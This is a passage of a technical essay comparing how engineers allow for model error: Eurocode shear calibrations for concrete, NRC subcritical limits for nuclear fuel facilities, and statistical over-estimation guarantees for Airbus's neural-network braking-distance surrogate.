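### Tested strength divided by predicted strength

Engineers can include model error in the calculation by treating it as one more random variable. Sýkora, Červenka and Holický (2012), in *Assessment of Model Uncertainties in the Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, follow the JCSS in defining it as a ratio, θ:

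true strength = θ × predicted strength

Each laboratory test gives one value of θ, the measured strength divided by the predicted one. An average above 1 means the formula underestimates strength, which is conservative. The scatter around the average shows how much the formula's error varies from one member to the next. Researchers must check that each specimen failed in the way they are studying, because a test that ends in bending failure does not directly measure a beam's shear strength.

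To derive a factor, assume that the logarithm of θ follows a normal distribution. For moderate scatter its standard deviation is roughly V. Moving α × β standard deviations below the average μ gives a cautious value of θ, μ × exp(−αβV). Dividing the predicted strength by the following factor reduces it to match:

γ = exp(αβV) / μ

The table uses a target index of 3.8 and the approximate averages and variations that Sýkora and colleagues drew from earlier studies of the Eurocode formulas.

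| Type of failure in concrete | Average θ | V | Factor if α = 0.32 | Factor if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Bending | 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Shear, no shear reinforcement | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.84 |
| Shear, with shear reinforcement | 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.70 |

The choice of α matters a great deal for shear. EN 1990 recommends 0.8 for strength variables, but Sýkora and colleagues use 0.32 because they assume that model error is not the main uncertainty in strength and that a separate factor covers the material. Using 0.8 for both model error and the material could be excessively cautious. About one member in nine would have a θ below the cautious value with 0.32, compared with about one in 850 with 0.8.

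For shear without reinforcement, the assumption behind 0.32 looks wrong. Slobbe and colleagues found that the square of α for model error ranged from about 0.25 to 0.75, compared with 0.10 for the square of 0.32. Model error generally made up more than 90% of the strength side's total contribution, so better information about the concrete would hardly have changed their result.

The factor of 0.90 in the last row of the table is below 1 because the formula underestimates strength so much on average that the bias more than makes up for the scatter. But Sýkora and colleagues report that θ falls as the amount and strength of the shear reinforcement increase, and that the formula may be unsafe for heavily reinforced members. A designer who relied on the average of 1.7 could therefore overestimate the strength of these members.

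A more detailed model doesn't necessarily have a smaller error. Finite element analysis should be more accurate on average than a simple formula, but its results may scatter more, because analysts have more choices to make and less experience to guide them. Published estimates of the error also conflict. For shear, JCSS guidance gives an average θ of 1.4 with a V of 0.25, which leads to a factor of 0.97 when α = 0.32. Another review that Sýkora and colleagues cite gives averages as low as 0.7 and a V of up to 0.4 for more difficult kinds of shear failure, and the same calculation with those values leads to a factor of 2.3. The 2005 Eurocode for concrete bridges recommended 1.06 for finite element analysis, which Sýkora and colleagues consider too low in most cases.

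### What a more accurate formula is worth

Slobbe and colleagues carried out a full calibration for shear in concrete members without shear reinforcement, such as many floor slabs and slab bridges. These members fail suddenly. The formula for them in Eurocode 2, the standard for concrete, is a fit to test results, and its units don't balance. They compared it with a formula from Model Code 2010, a document by an international concrete federation, using a database of shear tests compiled by an American and a German committee as the reference.

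The Eurocode formula had an average θ of 1.14 and a V of 0.24. The Model Code formula had a larger bias, with an average θ of 1.34, but less scatter, with a V of 0.19. A designer can correct bias by multiplying every prediction by the same number, but covering scatter requires a larger safety factor. After correcting each formula for bias, Slobbe and colleagues needed a factor of 1.53 for the Eurocode formula and 1.36 for the Model Code formula. At equal reliability, designers using the Model Code formula could count on about 13% more strength on average from the same members.

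That gain depends on the range of concretes. The resistance predicted by the Model Code formula drops suddenly at a concrete strength of 70 megapascals, although the real resistance doesn't. When the researchers included concretes of 60 and 80 megapascals, the best single factor rose from 1.36 to 1.50, which would cancel most of the gain. Designers working with ordinary concrete would then have to use a higher factor because of an error that occurs only near the drop. Restricting the formula's range or removing the drop seems better than raising the factor for everyone.

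Eurocode 2 applies its concrete factor of 1.5 to the uncorrected shear formula, but according to the calibration, reaching the target would take a factor of 1.80. The simple equation for γ gives nearly the same result, 1.81, with the researchers' values of θ and α = 0.8. If the tests represent normal use, members designed under the current rule are, on average, well below the official target reliability.

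Slobbe and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, because nobody has clearly documented what the 1.5 should cover. Experts they consulted in earlier work gave contradictory answers, much like the NASA engineers who disagreed about loads and analysis. Code committees had used the same 1.5 for well-understood failures such as bending and poorly understood ones such as shear, and compensated by adjusting constants inside the shear formula. Part of the margin is therefore in a coefficient where a designer wouldn't think to look for it.

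The new factors depend on judgement too. Leaving out one disputed source of uncertainty in the loads lowers the 1.53 to 1.42, and calibrating for traffic loads alone raises it to 1.59. The researchers call all such calibrations, including their own, "somewhat arbitrary" until engineers agree on common definitions and probability models.

### Adjusting a factor for one project

The second generation of the Eurocodes lets designers recalculate some of these factors. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* explains that Annex A of the 2023 concrete standard contains essentially the equation for γ above, with α = 0.8 and β = 3.8. V now combines the variation in material, dimensions and model error, and μ compares the average true strength with the calculated strength. Designers can use a smaller factor if they know more about these quantities and the manufacturer meets strict quality requirements.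 The standard also has a separate factor for shear without reinforcement, so the shear formula no longer has to use the same factor as bending.

The separate variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If material and model error each contribute 0.10, dimensions contribute 0.05, and μ is 1.1, the combined V is 0.15 and the factor is 1.43. If tests on the concrete halve the material variation, the factor drops to 1.32.

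If model error is 0.18 and the other two are 0.05 each, the factor is 1.64. Removing the material variation entirely would reduce it only to 1.60. A designer would therefore gain much more from load tests on similar members or a better formula than from taking more samples of concrete.

The annex's simplified equation applies only where the combined V is below 0.20, and it overstates β by up to 0.125 compared with the fuller procedure in EN 1990. A calculated β of 3.8 might therefore really be about 3.68, which raises the probability of failure from 7 to about 12 in 100,000. The error is in the unsafe direction but small compared with the disagreements about V.

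### Whether probabilities can replace factors

Some engineers have wanted to stop using the safety factor as a measure of safety. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace it, because the ratio of strength to load is itself a random quantity, and a single value of it has no engineering significance beyond marking the middle of the distribution. Designs A and B are good evidence for this view, because anyone who knew only that both had a factor of 1.5 would think them equally safe.

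Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both. They find probabilities useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty for the analysis to yield an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

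Hansson had earlier questioned the probabilities because engineers often have too few measurements to know which distribution a material's properties follow. The possible distributions may agree closely near the average but differ greatly in the tails, where failures occur. If strength and load in design A follow lognormal distributions instead of normal ones, with the same averages and variations, the probability of failure rises from 3 to 12 in 100,000. Engineers could not distinguish the two shapes with a few dozen measurements.

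Elishakoff argues that safety factors are much easier to understand in terms of reliability, and derives them for various distributions of stress and strength. Where the distribution is unknown, he uses inequalities that hold for any shape. One such inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev, limits the probability of failure to 1/(1 + β²). For design A, this limit is 1 in 17, or about 6%. Guaranteeing a probability of 7 in 100,000 this way would require an index β of about 118, which no practical building could reach. The very small probabilities in building codes therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

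He also proposes a factor that uses no probabilities, based on a stated set of possible loads and strengths. If the load in design A can never exceed 1.3 and the strength can never fall below 1.35, the part is safe. This worst-case bound depends on both limits being accurate. If the strength formula is 15% too optimistic, the lowest strength is 1.15, which is less than the highest load, so the part could fail.

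A different defence treats safety factors as practical rules for making decisions. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell compare them with a three-second version of the two-second rule for drivers, which is easy to follow and already reflects a compromise between speed and safety. They regard a safety factor as a way to reach a decision, not as the standard that makes the decision right. The factor lets a designer stop once the structure is safe enough, even if a full analysis might find a better balance of cost and risk.

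This explains why factors are useful, but design B shows that a rule can also end the search too early. Clausen and Cantwell warn that using a factor can lead to conclusions that the data don't support. They invent a substance that harms no rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by the usual 10 for the difference between species gives 0.4 as a safe dose for humans. A statistical analysis of the invented data puts the highest safe dose anywhere between 0.15 and 33, so 0.4 might be too much. With poorer data this range would be wider, but the rule would still give 0.4.

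Reliability engineers don't generally claim to predict how many buildings will collapse. Vrouwenvelder writes that there is usually too little data to interpret the probabilities as frequencies. He treats them as degrees of belief, which engineers use to make decisions and can update when they inspect a structure. Engineers can still use these notional probabilities to compare designs consistently. Köhler and colleagues similarly say that the absolute values of their indices depend on many assumptions, but that the spread between designs is more robust. They add that different countries have used the different combination rules for about 20 years, with no reports of higher failure rates as a result.

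A is still clearly safer than B even if both formulas have an additional model error of 10%, which lowers the indices to 2.56 and 1.49. But if only A's formula has a model error, and it is larger than about 18%, B is safer, and a calculation that omits the error ranks the two designs in the wrong order. Comparing indices is therefore reasonable for designs whose formulas have similar test records, but much less reliable between a familiar kind of structure and a new one.

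The two camps disagree less about unforeseen dangers than their argument suggests. Vrouwenvelder also leaves human error and overlooked hazards mostly outside the calculation. Engineers deal with human error through quality assurance, and with overlooked hazards through robustness, which means designing a structure so that local damage doesn't spread and cause total collapse. Hansson's second barriers serve a similar purpose. But calculating factors precisely can remove useful slack. An old factor of 1.5 may have contained some that nobody had accounted for. If a committee recalculates the factor to hit the target exactly, the new one covers overlooked dangers only by luck.

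As an early compromise, *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) kept the two kinds of allowance separate. It combined an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge, which left room for judgement. In design A, the known variation in strength and load accounts for the original factor of 1.5. Keeping the index at 4.0 while also covering a model error of 10% requires an uncertainty factor of 1.31. If nobody has tested the formula, the engineer has to guess the model error. A guess of 5% gives an uncertainty factor of 1.07, and a guess of 15% gives 1.89.

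## The added margin in nuclear criticality safety

Nuclear engineers also account for known and unknown errors separately. Before comparing a calculated result with its limit, they lower the limit by the errors they have measured, then by a further amount for any errors nobody has found.

Fissile material, such as uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. The effective multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. At k = 0.95, 1,000 neutrons produce 950, then about 902, and the chain dies out. At k = 1, the system is critical and the reaction sustains itself. A reactor has to reach k = 1, but a storage rack, a shipping cask or a tank in a fuel factory must stay below it.

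Federal rules require American fuel plants to show that every process stays subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin. *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) explains how staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, judge that margin. The guidance is now an appendix to the NRC's review plan for these plants.

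Flooding a uranium store to measure its k could be dangerous, so engineers calculate it. Most use a Monte Carlo code, which follows the random paths of many simulated neutrons. The code needs cross sections, which are measured probabilities that a neutron will be absorbed by an atom, bounce off it or split it. With modern codes, errors in these data usually matter more than errors in the method of calculation, according to *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, a 2025 report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the NRC.

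### Experiments at exactly k = 1

Engineers test a code by running it on critical experiments, which are laboratory assemblies that researchers adjusted until they were just critical. The true k of such an assembly is very close to 1, and the difference between the calculated and true values is the bias. Researchers have carried out thousands of these experiments, and an international handbook describes many of them in enough detail to model.

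The procedure leads to an upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k that a plant may accept. The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology*, which dates from 2001, gives it as

limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin − allowance for extrapolation

The administrative margin, commonly 0.05, allows for unknown errors. The last term is zero if the plant's systems lie within the range of the experiments.

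As an illustration, suppose a code gives an average k of 0.992 for a set of critical experiments, so its bias is −0.008, and the uncertainty in that bias is 0.010. The limit is then

1.000 − 0.008 − 0.010 − 0.050 = 0.932

Monte Carlo results have random scatter, so engineers add two standard deviations to the calculated k before comparing it with the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a tank with a calculated k of 0.925 counts as 0.927 and passes, while a tank at 0.931 counts as 0.933 and fails. The best estimate of the true k of a system exactly at the limit is 0.940, because the code underestimates k by 0.008.

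A code that overestimates k is conservative. But if its average result for the experiments is 1.008, the engineer must treat the bias as zero and can't raise the limit. The NRC staff's reason is that crediting this bias would move the limit in the unsafe direction without a clear understanding of why the code is wrong. By contrast, the factor of 0.90 calculated for concrete with shear reinforcement did take credit for a favourable bias.

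### One set of experiments and three statistical methods

The NRC's 2001 guide works through 25 experiments. The calculated values average 0.9998, so the code looks almost perfect. But they scatter, and the guide's measure of that scatter is 0.0106. To be 95% confident that 95% of such results lie above a line, an engineer with 25 experiments must draw the line 2.292 times the scatter below the average, at 0.9756. (With ten experiments the multiplier would be 2.911.)

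This calculation assumes that the results follow a normal distribution with no trend. The guide applies two other methods to the same data, and the outcomes differ more than one would expect from the near-perfect average. The last column shows the values after subtracting an administrative margin of 0.02, the smallest the guide allows.

| Method | Before the margin | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, no trend | 0.9756 | 0.9556 |
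| No assumed distribution | 0.9597 | 0.9397 |
| Trend, at 133 hydrogen atoms per uranium-235 atom | 0.9758 | 0.9558 |
| Trend, at 972 hydrogen atoms per uranium-235 atom | 0.9515 | 0.9315 |

Hydrogen, usually in water, slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. The calculated k averages about 1.009 for the eight experiments with the least hydrogen and about 0.987 for the two with the most. The code therefore overestimates k when there is little hydrogen and underestimates it when there is a lot, and the errors nearly cancel in the overall average. An engineer who ignored this trend would set the limit for the wettest systems 0.024 higher than the trend method does, which is more than the 0.02 reserved for unknown errors. The guide recommends the simple method only where no trend is apparent.

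The choice between the first two rows of the table depends on whether the data pass a test for normality. The 25 results pass, scoring 0.9182 against a threshold of 0.918. If the engineer uses a weighted average in the test, which the guide also permits, the results score 0.9177 and fail, and the limit drops by 0.016. Without assuming a distribution, an engineer needs at least 59 experiments to reach the usual 95% confidence. With fewer, the guide requires the engineer to subtract a further penalty.

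### The area of applicability

A measured bias applies only to systems that resemble the experiments. Criticality engineers call this range of systems the area of applicability and define it by materials, geometry and neutron energy. It corresponds to the validated domain described in the earlier sections.

The NRC's 2001 guide gives criteria for how closely an experiment should match the system being evaluated. Both should contain the same fissionable element and, for uranium with 5% to 10% uranium-235, their enrichments should be within 2.5 percentage points of each other. The ratio of hydrogen to fissile atoms should be within 20%, and the neutrons should be in the same energy range. Geometry matters less, so for simple shapes the average distance across the object may differ by up to half. Experienced specialists agreed on these figures, which the guide describes as necessarily conservative.

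Abnormal conditions are harder to match with experiments. Experiments with intact fuel assemblies in water may represent a storage pool very well but provide little information about the same assemblies when they are damaged or only partly flooded.

Since 2004 engineers have also been able to calculate how similar an experiment is to the plant. The software works out how much k changes with each cross section in both systems, and combines this with the uncertainty of each cross section to give a correlation coefficient, c_k. A value near 1 means that errors in the nuclear data would shift the calculated k of both systems in the same way, so they should have nearly the same bias. In 2006 the NRC staff treated 0.95 or more as very high similarity and advised against relying on anything below 0.90. They called these thresholds tentative and told reviewers not to use the software as a black box.

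The coefficient can also mislead. A strong neutron absorber stops nearly every neutron that reaches it, so a small change in its cross section hardly alters k, even if the design depends on the absorber. An experiment without the absorber could therefore still have a high coefficient. The NRC's 2025 report notes this problem and adds that updates to estimated cross-section uncertainties have significantly changed how similar some systems appear.

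### What remains after subtracting the measured errors

Subtracting the bias and its uncertainty accounts for errors that show up in the experiments. The administrative margin allows for errors that the experiments may not reveal. No set of experiments covers every combination of materials and shapes in a plant, and nobody knows exactly how the remaining differences affect k. The code may also contain mistakes.

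Some licensees tried to justify the margin with statistics. They calculated the limit by two methods, one with an explicit administrative margin and one without, and argued that the margin was large enough if the method that included it gave the lower limit. The NRC staff reject this argument. Passing the comparison is necessary, but it shows only that the margin covers the random errors included in the other method. Both methods use the same experiments, so they would miss the same systematic error.

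The NRC's documents have disagreed on whether the margin also covers variations in the plant. Its 2001 guide says the margin isn't intended to cover process upsets, yet bases the margin's size on how well operators can control the process. In the guide's example, a container may be half an inch larger or smaller than designed, which changes k by 0.01, and the guide considers a margin of 0.02 justified. Five years later, the NRC staff wrote that people often assume the margin covers such variations, but that this is wrong. According to the staff, the margin covers only unknown errors in calculating k, and engineers must allow for tolerances and process variations separately. The later reading is easier to defend because it prevents the double counting that threatened the aircraft structures.

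The staff guidance sets a minimum margin of 0.02 even under the best conditions, and some evidence supports this number. Cross sections are generally uncertain by 1% to 2%, although this doesn't translate directly into the same error in k. Mistakes found in criticality codes have changed k by about 1% to 2%. The staff concede that larger undiscovered errors are possible. Engineers can reduce that risk by modelling similar experiments with the same code options they use for the plant, so that a mistake in the code shows up as bias.

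### Arguments for a smaller margin

A margin in k costs money because it limits how much material a plant can store or process, so plant operators have asked for smaller margins. Faster computers have also led engineers to build more realistic models, which often removes conservatism that the simplifications had provided. The NRC staff consider the administrative margin more important to safety for both reasons, and they expect a stronger justification for a smaller one.

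Conservative modelling is the easiest justification to quantify. An engineer might assume that a solution always has the most reactive concentration, or leave out the steel that absorbs neutrons in the real vessel. Such practices generally raise the calculated k by at least several hundredths. The distance to criticality is at least the sum of this increase and the administrative margin, so a margin of 0.03 with 0.04 of modelling conservatism protects as well as a margin of 0.05 with 0.02. The plant may count only the conservatism beyond tolerances and credible process variations, and it must commit to the modelling practice for the life of the facility.

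A plant that adds 0.02 of conservatism to its models and reduces the margin by 0.02 stays as far from criticality as before. If it reduces the margin by the same amount but only cites conservatism the models already had, it ends up 0.02 closer. The staff can still approve that reduction, but the plant has to justify the smaller margin with other evidence.

They also accept several less quantifiable arguments:

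- The experiments are nearly identical to the plant's system. This is most plausible for finished fuel assemblies, where pellets, cladding and spacing can all match.
- Independent evidence shows that the system is subcritical. Extensive analysis and reactor experience show that a single flooded fuel assembly of the usual type can't go critical, so its safety doesn't rest on the calculation alone.
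- The system's k is unusually insensitive to errors in the data. If the cross section of boron would have to be wrong by 50% to change k by 1%, an error of a few percent hardly matters.
- The smaller margin applies only to abnormal conditions that are unlikely to arise. A greater chance that the calculation is wrong is then offset by the small chance that anyone will depend on it.

The staff treat an adequate validation as the minimum, so it is not on the list. They may ask for a larger margin if there are few similar experiments, if the plant has discarded more than about 2% of its results as outliers, or if some group of experiments gives clearly lower values than the rest.

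### Whether 0.05 is arbitrary

People in the nuclear industry have also called the administrative margin the "arbitrary margin", because no calculation leads to 0.05 and the same difference in k can mean very different things in two vessels.

Suppose an extra kilogram of uranium raises k by 0.01 in one tank and by 0.05 in another. A margin of 0.05 then corresponds to five extra kilograms in the first tank but only one in the second. The NRC staff give more extreme examples. Dry uranium dioxide powder can have a k far below 1 yet become critical with only the addition of water. Natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1 but cannot become critical in any quantity.

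The staff answer by distinguishing the "margin of subcriticality", which is the distance in k, from the "margin of safety", which is the distance in a physical quantity such as mass or water content. The administrative margin is part of the margin of subcriticality and reflects confidence in the calculation. For the margin of safety, plants rely on operating limits and controls. If water could credibly get into the powder, the engineer has to calculate k for the wet powder as well, even if k for the dry powder is low.

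This is a good reply to the complaint about kilograms, but it doesn't fully justify using the same 0.05 everywhere. A system that responds strongly to an extra kilogram can also respond strongly to an error in its modelled composition, so the error in k varies between systems. The staff accept this, and plants with highly enriched uranium have had larger margins than those with low-enriched uranium because their systems are more sensitive. The cross sections of uranium-235 are better known than those of uranium-238, which partly offsets the difference.

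The staff base the size of the margin only on custom and judgement. They write that 0.05 has generally been acceptable for typical low-enriched plants without detailed technical justification, provided that the validation meets industry guidelines, there are enough similar experiments, and no materials or technologies are new to the industry. They also say that the chance of a supposedly subcritical process being critical can't in general be quantified. So the 0.05, like the aircraft factor of 1.5, isn't based on a reliability index. Its purpose is much narrower, though, because engineers have already subtracted the bias and dealt with variations in the plant elsewhere.

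### Beyond the benchmark experiments

If a plant's system lies outside the area of applicability, the engineer first looks for more experiments. If none are suitable, under the NRC's guide the engineer runs calculations that vary only the quantity in question to see how the bias changes, then adds a further allowance. Going 5% to 10% beyond the tested range normally requires extra margin. Beyond 10%, the guide calls for more experiments or, if none are available, a detailed technical basis. In the example with 25 experiments, the guide uses an assumed allowance of 0.03, which together with the margin of 0.02 lowers the simple limit from 0.9756 to 0.9256.

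The NRC staff don't accept judgement alone as grounds for extrapolating the bias beyond the experimental data. Uncertainty grows with distance from the experiments, and new physical effects may appear, so a bias that becomes more favourable towards the edge of the data doesn't show that going further is safe. Large gaps within the range need similar care, and the staff suggest treating a gap as large if it is wider than about 20% of the range.

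Shortages of experiments have become a bigger problem. According to the foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017), researchers did most of the existing experiments when plants handled different materials, and they now do fewer. This voluntary standard, known as ANSI/ANS-8.24, first appeared in 2007, and the 2017 revision added provisions for cases with few or no critical benchmarks. The society reaffirmed the revision in 2023, and its *Nuclear Criticality Safety Consensus Committee (NCSCC) Organizational Chart* (2026) still lists that version in August 2026.

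In the 1980s, French researchers made fuel rods with uranium and plutonium in roughly the proportions found in spent reactor fuel, and tested them in 156 critical arrangements. The rods match typical discharged fuel very well, but they contain none of the neutron-absorbing fission products that build up in a reactor. The tests therefore leave a gap in validation for plants that rely on those fission products to absorb neutrons.

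Operating reactors contain real used fuel and are critical, but no licence has yet relied on them as the main source of validation data. According to the NRC's 2025 report, this is because temperature, power and water density vary throughout the core, and nobody measures all the local values. An engineer has to approximate them, so even a perfect code would not necessarily give k = 1 for the resulting model. Part of the apparent bias could come from the description of the reactor rather than the code.

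The same report warns that adding experiments doesn't improve the set if they are less similar to the plant, or if they share the same fuel and apparatus and hence the same hidden errors. It also says that extra margin can't compensate for a poorly characterised system or an inaccurate calculation, much as Zipay and colleagues did not accept a high safety factor as a substitute for a strength test.

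A project can sometimes proceed despite a missing experiment. The NRC's *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation*, also from April 2025, recommends ways to estimate a margin for a specific gap. Its cases include a drum of TRISO fuel, tiny grains of uranium dioxide coated in carbon and silicon carbide. The NRC had already considered the approach for uranium enriched above 5%, for which few experiments covered systems with little hydrogen. It said designers could use calculated sensitivities to set margins large enough to cover the missing benchmarks.

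Suppose a 1% change in a hypothetical material's cross section changes k by 0.0003, and the cross section is uncertain by 10%. Without an experiment on that material, k is uncertain by about 0.003, and an engineer who wants two standard deviations would subtract 0.006. Someone else can check this allowance, which they can't do with the general margin of 0.05. But the calculation covers only errors in the nuclear data, and it relies on the published uncertainty. If the 10% should have been 30%, the required allowance would be 0.018, and the engineer might never find out without an experiment.

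## Airbus's braking-distance network, shifted to over-estimate

Researchers at Airbus and at IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse, trained a small neural network to replace a physics model of aircraft braking. They ran the physics model under hundreds of thousands of simulated conditions and set a margin from the network's errors. Because their reference was a computer program, they could run it as often as they liked, whereas nuclear engineers may have only 25 experiments with which to test a criticality code and can't easily get more.

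Airbus engineers have detailed physics models that the authorities have validated, but these need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A system with a fast estimate of braking distance could warn a crew on approach that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Airbus has developed a warning system for this, the Runway Overrun Prevention System, which *An Embedded Decision Support System for Runway Safety and Excursion Avoidance* (2024) lists among existing products. EUROCAE, the European aviation electronics standards body, issued a performance standard for such systems in 2017.

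A network that imitates the physics model will sometimes be wrong in each direction. If it over-estimates the stopping distance, the crew may break off a landing that would have been safe. If it under-estimates the distance, they may land on a runway that is too short. The researchers therefore treat over-estimating as the conservative direction and define safety by it. (False alarms have some cost in safety too, since crews may learn to ignore them.)

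### Safe with probability 1 − ε

Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, call a surrogate (1 − ε)-safe if

P(surrogate's distance ≥ reference's distance) ≥ 1 − ε

for landing conditions drawn at random from a stated distribution. With ε = 0.001, the network may under-estimate the distance in at most one case in 1,000. The definition ignores the size of the error, so an under-estimate of one metre counts as much as one of 500 metres.

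To estimate this probability, the researchers draw n sets of conditions, run both models on each, and count the under-estimates. The true rate could be higher than the observed one, and Bernstein's inequality limits by how much. In a standard form, the true rate p and the observed rate p̂ satisfy

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p(1 − p)L / n) + L / (3n), where L = ln(1/δ)

except with probability δ. The unknown p appears on both sides, but the inequality is easy to solve. For 181,000 samples with no under-estimates and δ = 10⁻⁹, it gives a rate of at most 3 in 10,000.

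The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, and it is very small when under-estimates are rare. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but ignores the variance, so it would give a looser bound of 76 in 10,000 from the same data.

δ is easy to confuse with ε. It is the probability of having drawn a sample so unrepresentative that the stated limit on the error rate is false, so a δ of 10⁻⁹ doesn't mean that one landing in a billion goes wrong. δ affects the bound only through the logarithmic term L, so reducing it from 5% to one in a billion makes L only about seven times as large. Reducing ε by a factor of seven takes roughly seven times as many samples.

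### Adding the largest under-estimate

Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, reports an experiment with 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. A network trained in the ordinary way under-estimated the braking distance in 55% of test cases. This is roughly what one should expect, because ordinary training minimises the mean squared error, which penalises over-estimates and under-estimates equally. Even an accurate network will therefore be slightly low about half the time.

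The correction adds the same margin to every braking distance the network predicts. This margin is the network's largest shortfall below the physics model in the calibration set. If that shortfall is 12 metres, every prediction increases by 12 metres.

The shift was large enough to remove every under-estimate from the calibration set, so their absence is not by itself evidence of safety. A terrible network, or one calibrated on only ten cases, would also have no under-estimates after its own shift. The form of Bernstein's inequality above assumes that the engineer fixed the network and the shift before seeing the data.

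Suppose instead that the engineer lists 1,000 possible shifts in advance and picks one after seeing the results. For each shift, there is a small chance δ that the calibration set is misleading, and the engineer may pick a shift for which it is. The chance that the bound fails for at least one shift could be as high as 1,000δ. To keep that chance at 10⁻⁹, the engineer has to use δ = 10⁻¹² for each shift, which weakens the guarantee from 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

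In reality the shift can be any positive number. The problem is still manageable because a larger shift can remove under-estimates but never create any. Ducoffe and her co-authors proved a bound that holds for all shifts simultaneously, so it also holds for one chosen from the calibration data. As before, the bound is the observed rate plus a small remainder.

For the braking-distance networks, the bound guarantees an under-estimation rate of at most 4 in 10,000 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The observed rate on the test set was at most 1 in 100,000, or at most one under-estimate in 181,000 cases.

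| Error minimised in training | Under-estimates before the shift | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 55% | 5.3 | 142 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 53% | 5.7 | 112 |
| Shifted squared error | – | – | 94 |

(The slides print the same label beside 112 and 142. The 142 presumably belongs to ordinary squared error.)

The slides don't state the size of the shift, but one can estimate it from these numbers. If a network's errors average zero, adding t to every prediction raises the mean squared error by t². The increase from 5.3 to 142 therefore implies a shift of about 12 (metres, if the distances are in metres). Before the shift, the typical error was about 2.3, so the largest under-estimate was around five times that. The shift adds this amount to the predicted distance for every landing.

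Separate shifts for different conditions could reduce this over-estimation. If the largest errors all occur on wet runways, dry landings don't need as large a shift. But each group would have fewer calibration samples. With ten equal groups, the guaranteed limit on the rate of under-estimates would be about ten times as high in each group.

### The largest of n errors

When the engineer always uses the largest observed under-estimate, a simpler argument gives a better guarantee. Let q be an under-estimate so large that only a fraction ε of all cases reach it. If even one of the n calibration cases reaches q, the shift is at least q, and the shifted network under-estimates in no more than a fraction ε of cases. The shift can be too small only if all n cases fall below q. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that they all do is

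(1 − ε)ⁿ

This order-statistics rule is often named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the number of cases n must be large enough that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. This value is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.048 for 59, which is why the criticality guide specifies 59 experiments when the engineer assumes no distribution.

Engineers who analyse reactor accidents use the same number. They run a simulation 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest fuel temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below it. This holds for any number of uncertain inputs.

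For the braking-distance network, setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to 10⁻⁹ with n = 181,000 gives ε = 1.1 in 10,000. The published bound, which uses the same data and the same δ, is 4 in 10,000, more than three times as large. It is looser partly because it holds for every shift an engineer might choose, including those that leave some calibration cases uncovered.

The rule also works for smaller shifts if the engineer decides in advance how many cases to leave uncovered. Ignoring the ten largest under-estimates and using the eleventh would raise the guaranteed rate from 1.1 to 2.4 in 10,000. The smaller shift might be worthwhile if a few extreme cases determine the larger one, but someone would first have to check why those cases are extreme.

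The test set can also provide a guarantee. Nobody used it to choose the shift, so an ordinary bound for a fixed network applies. With one under-estimate in 181,000 cases, an exact calculation gives an under-estimate rate of at most 1.3 in 10,000 for the same δ.

The rates these guarantees allow are all much higher than the expected rate. If 181,000 calibration cases and one new case come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the largest under-estimate. The new case's under-estimate therefore exceeds the shift with a probability of about 1 in 181,001, averaged over possible calibration sets. Conformal prediction, which researchers also apply to neural controllers, rests on this argument. An airline with 1,000 landings a day, all from the sampled distribution, should expect an under-estimate about twice a year, but the published guarantee excludes only rates above one every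 two and a half days.

More samples would narrow the gap, but slowly. To guarantee an under-estimate rate of one in a billion at δ = 10⁻⁹, the engineer would need about 21 billion runs without one.

### Training with the shift in mind

The network with the lowest mean squared error isn't necessarily the best after shifting. Suppose two networks are tested on 100 landings. Network A is 2 metres too high in half and 2 metres too low in the rest. Network B is exactly right in 99 and 10 metres too low in one.

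A has the lower mean squared error after shifting, although B's is lower before, at 1 compared with 4. A needs a shift of only 2 metres, which raises its mean squared error to 8. B needs a shift of 10 metres, which makes 99 previously perfect predictions 10 metres too long and raises its error to 99.

Ducoffe and her co-authors therefore add an estimate of the eventual shift to the loss that training minimises, and call the result the shifted mean squared error. The asymmetric version in the table penalises under-estimates more heavily than over-estimates, but doesn't directly target the worst under-estimate. The final mean squared error was 142 with ordinary training and 94 with the shifted loss. The typical error is the square root of that figure, so it fell by a smaller proportion, from about 11.9 to 9.7.

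Most of the accuracy loss therefore remains even with the better training method. The network's typical error is still more than four times its original value of 2.3. Whether this matters depends on the runway. An extra 10 metres is little on one of 2,500 metres.

### A proof for every landing

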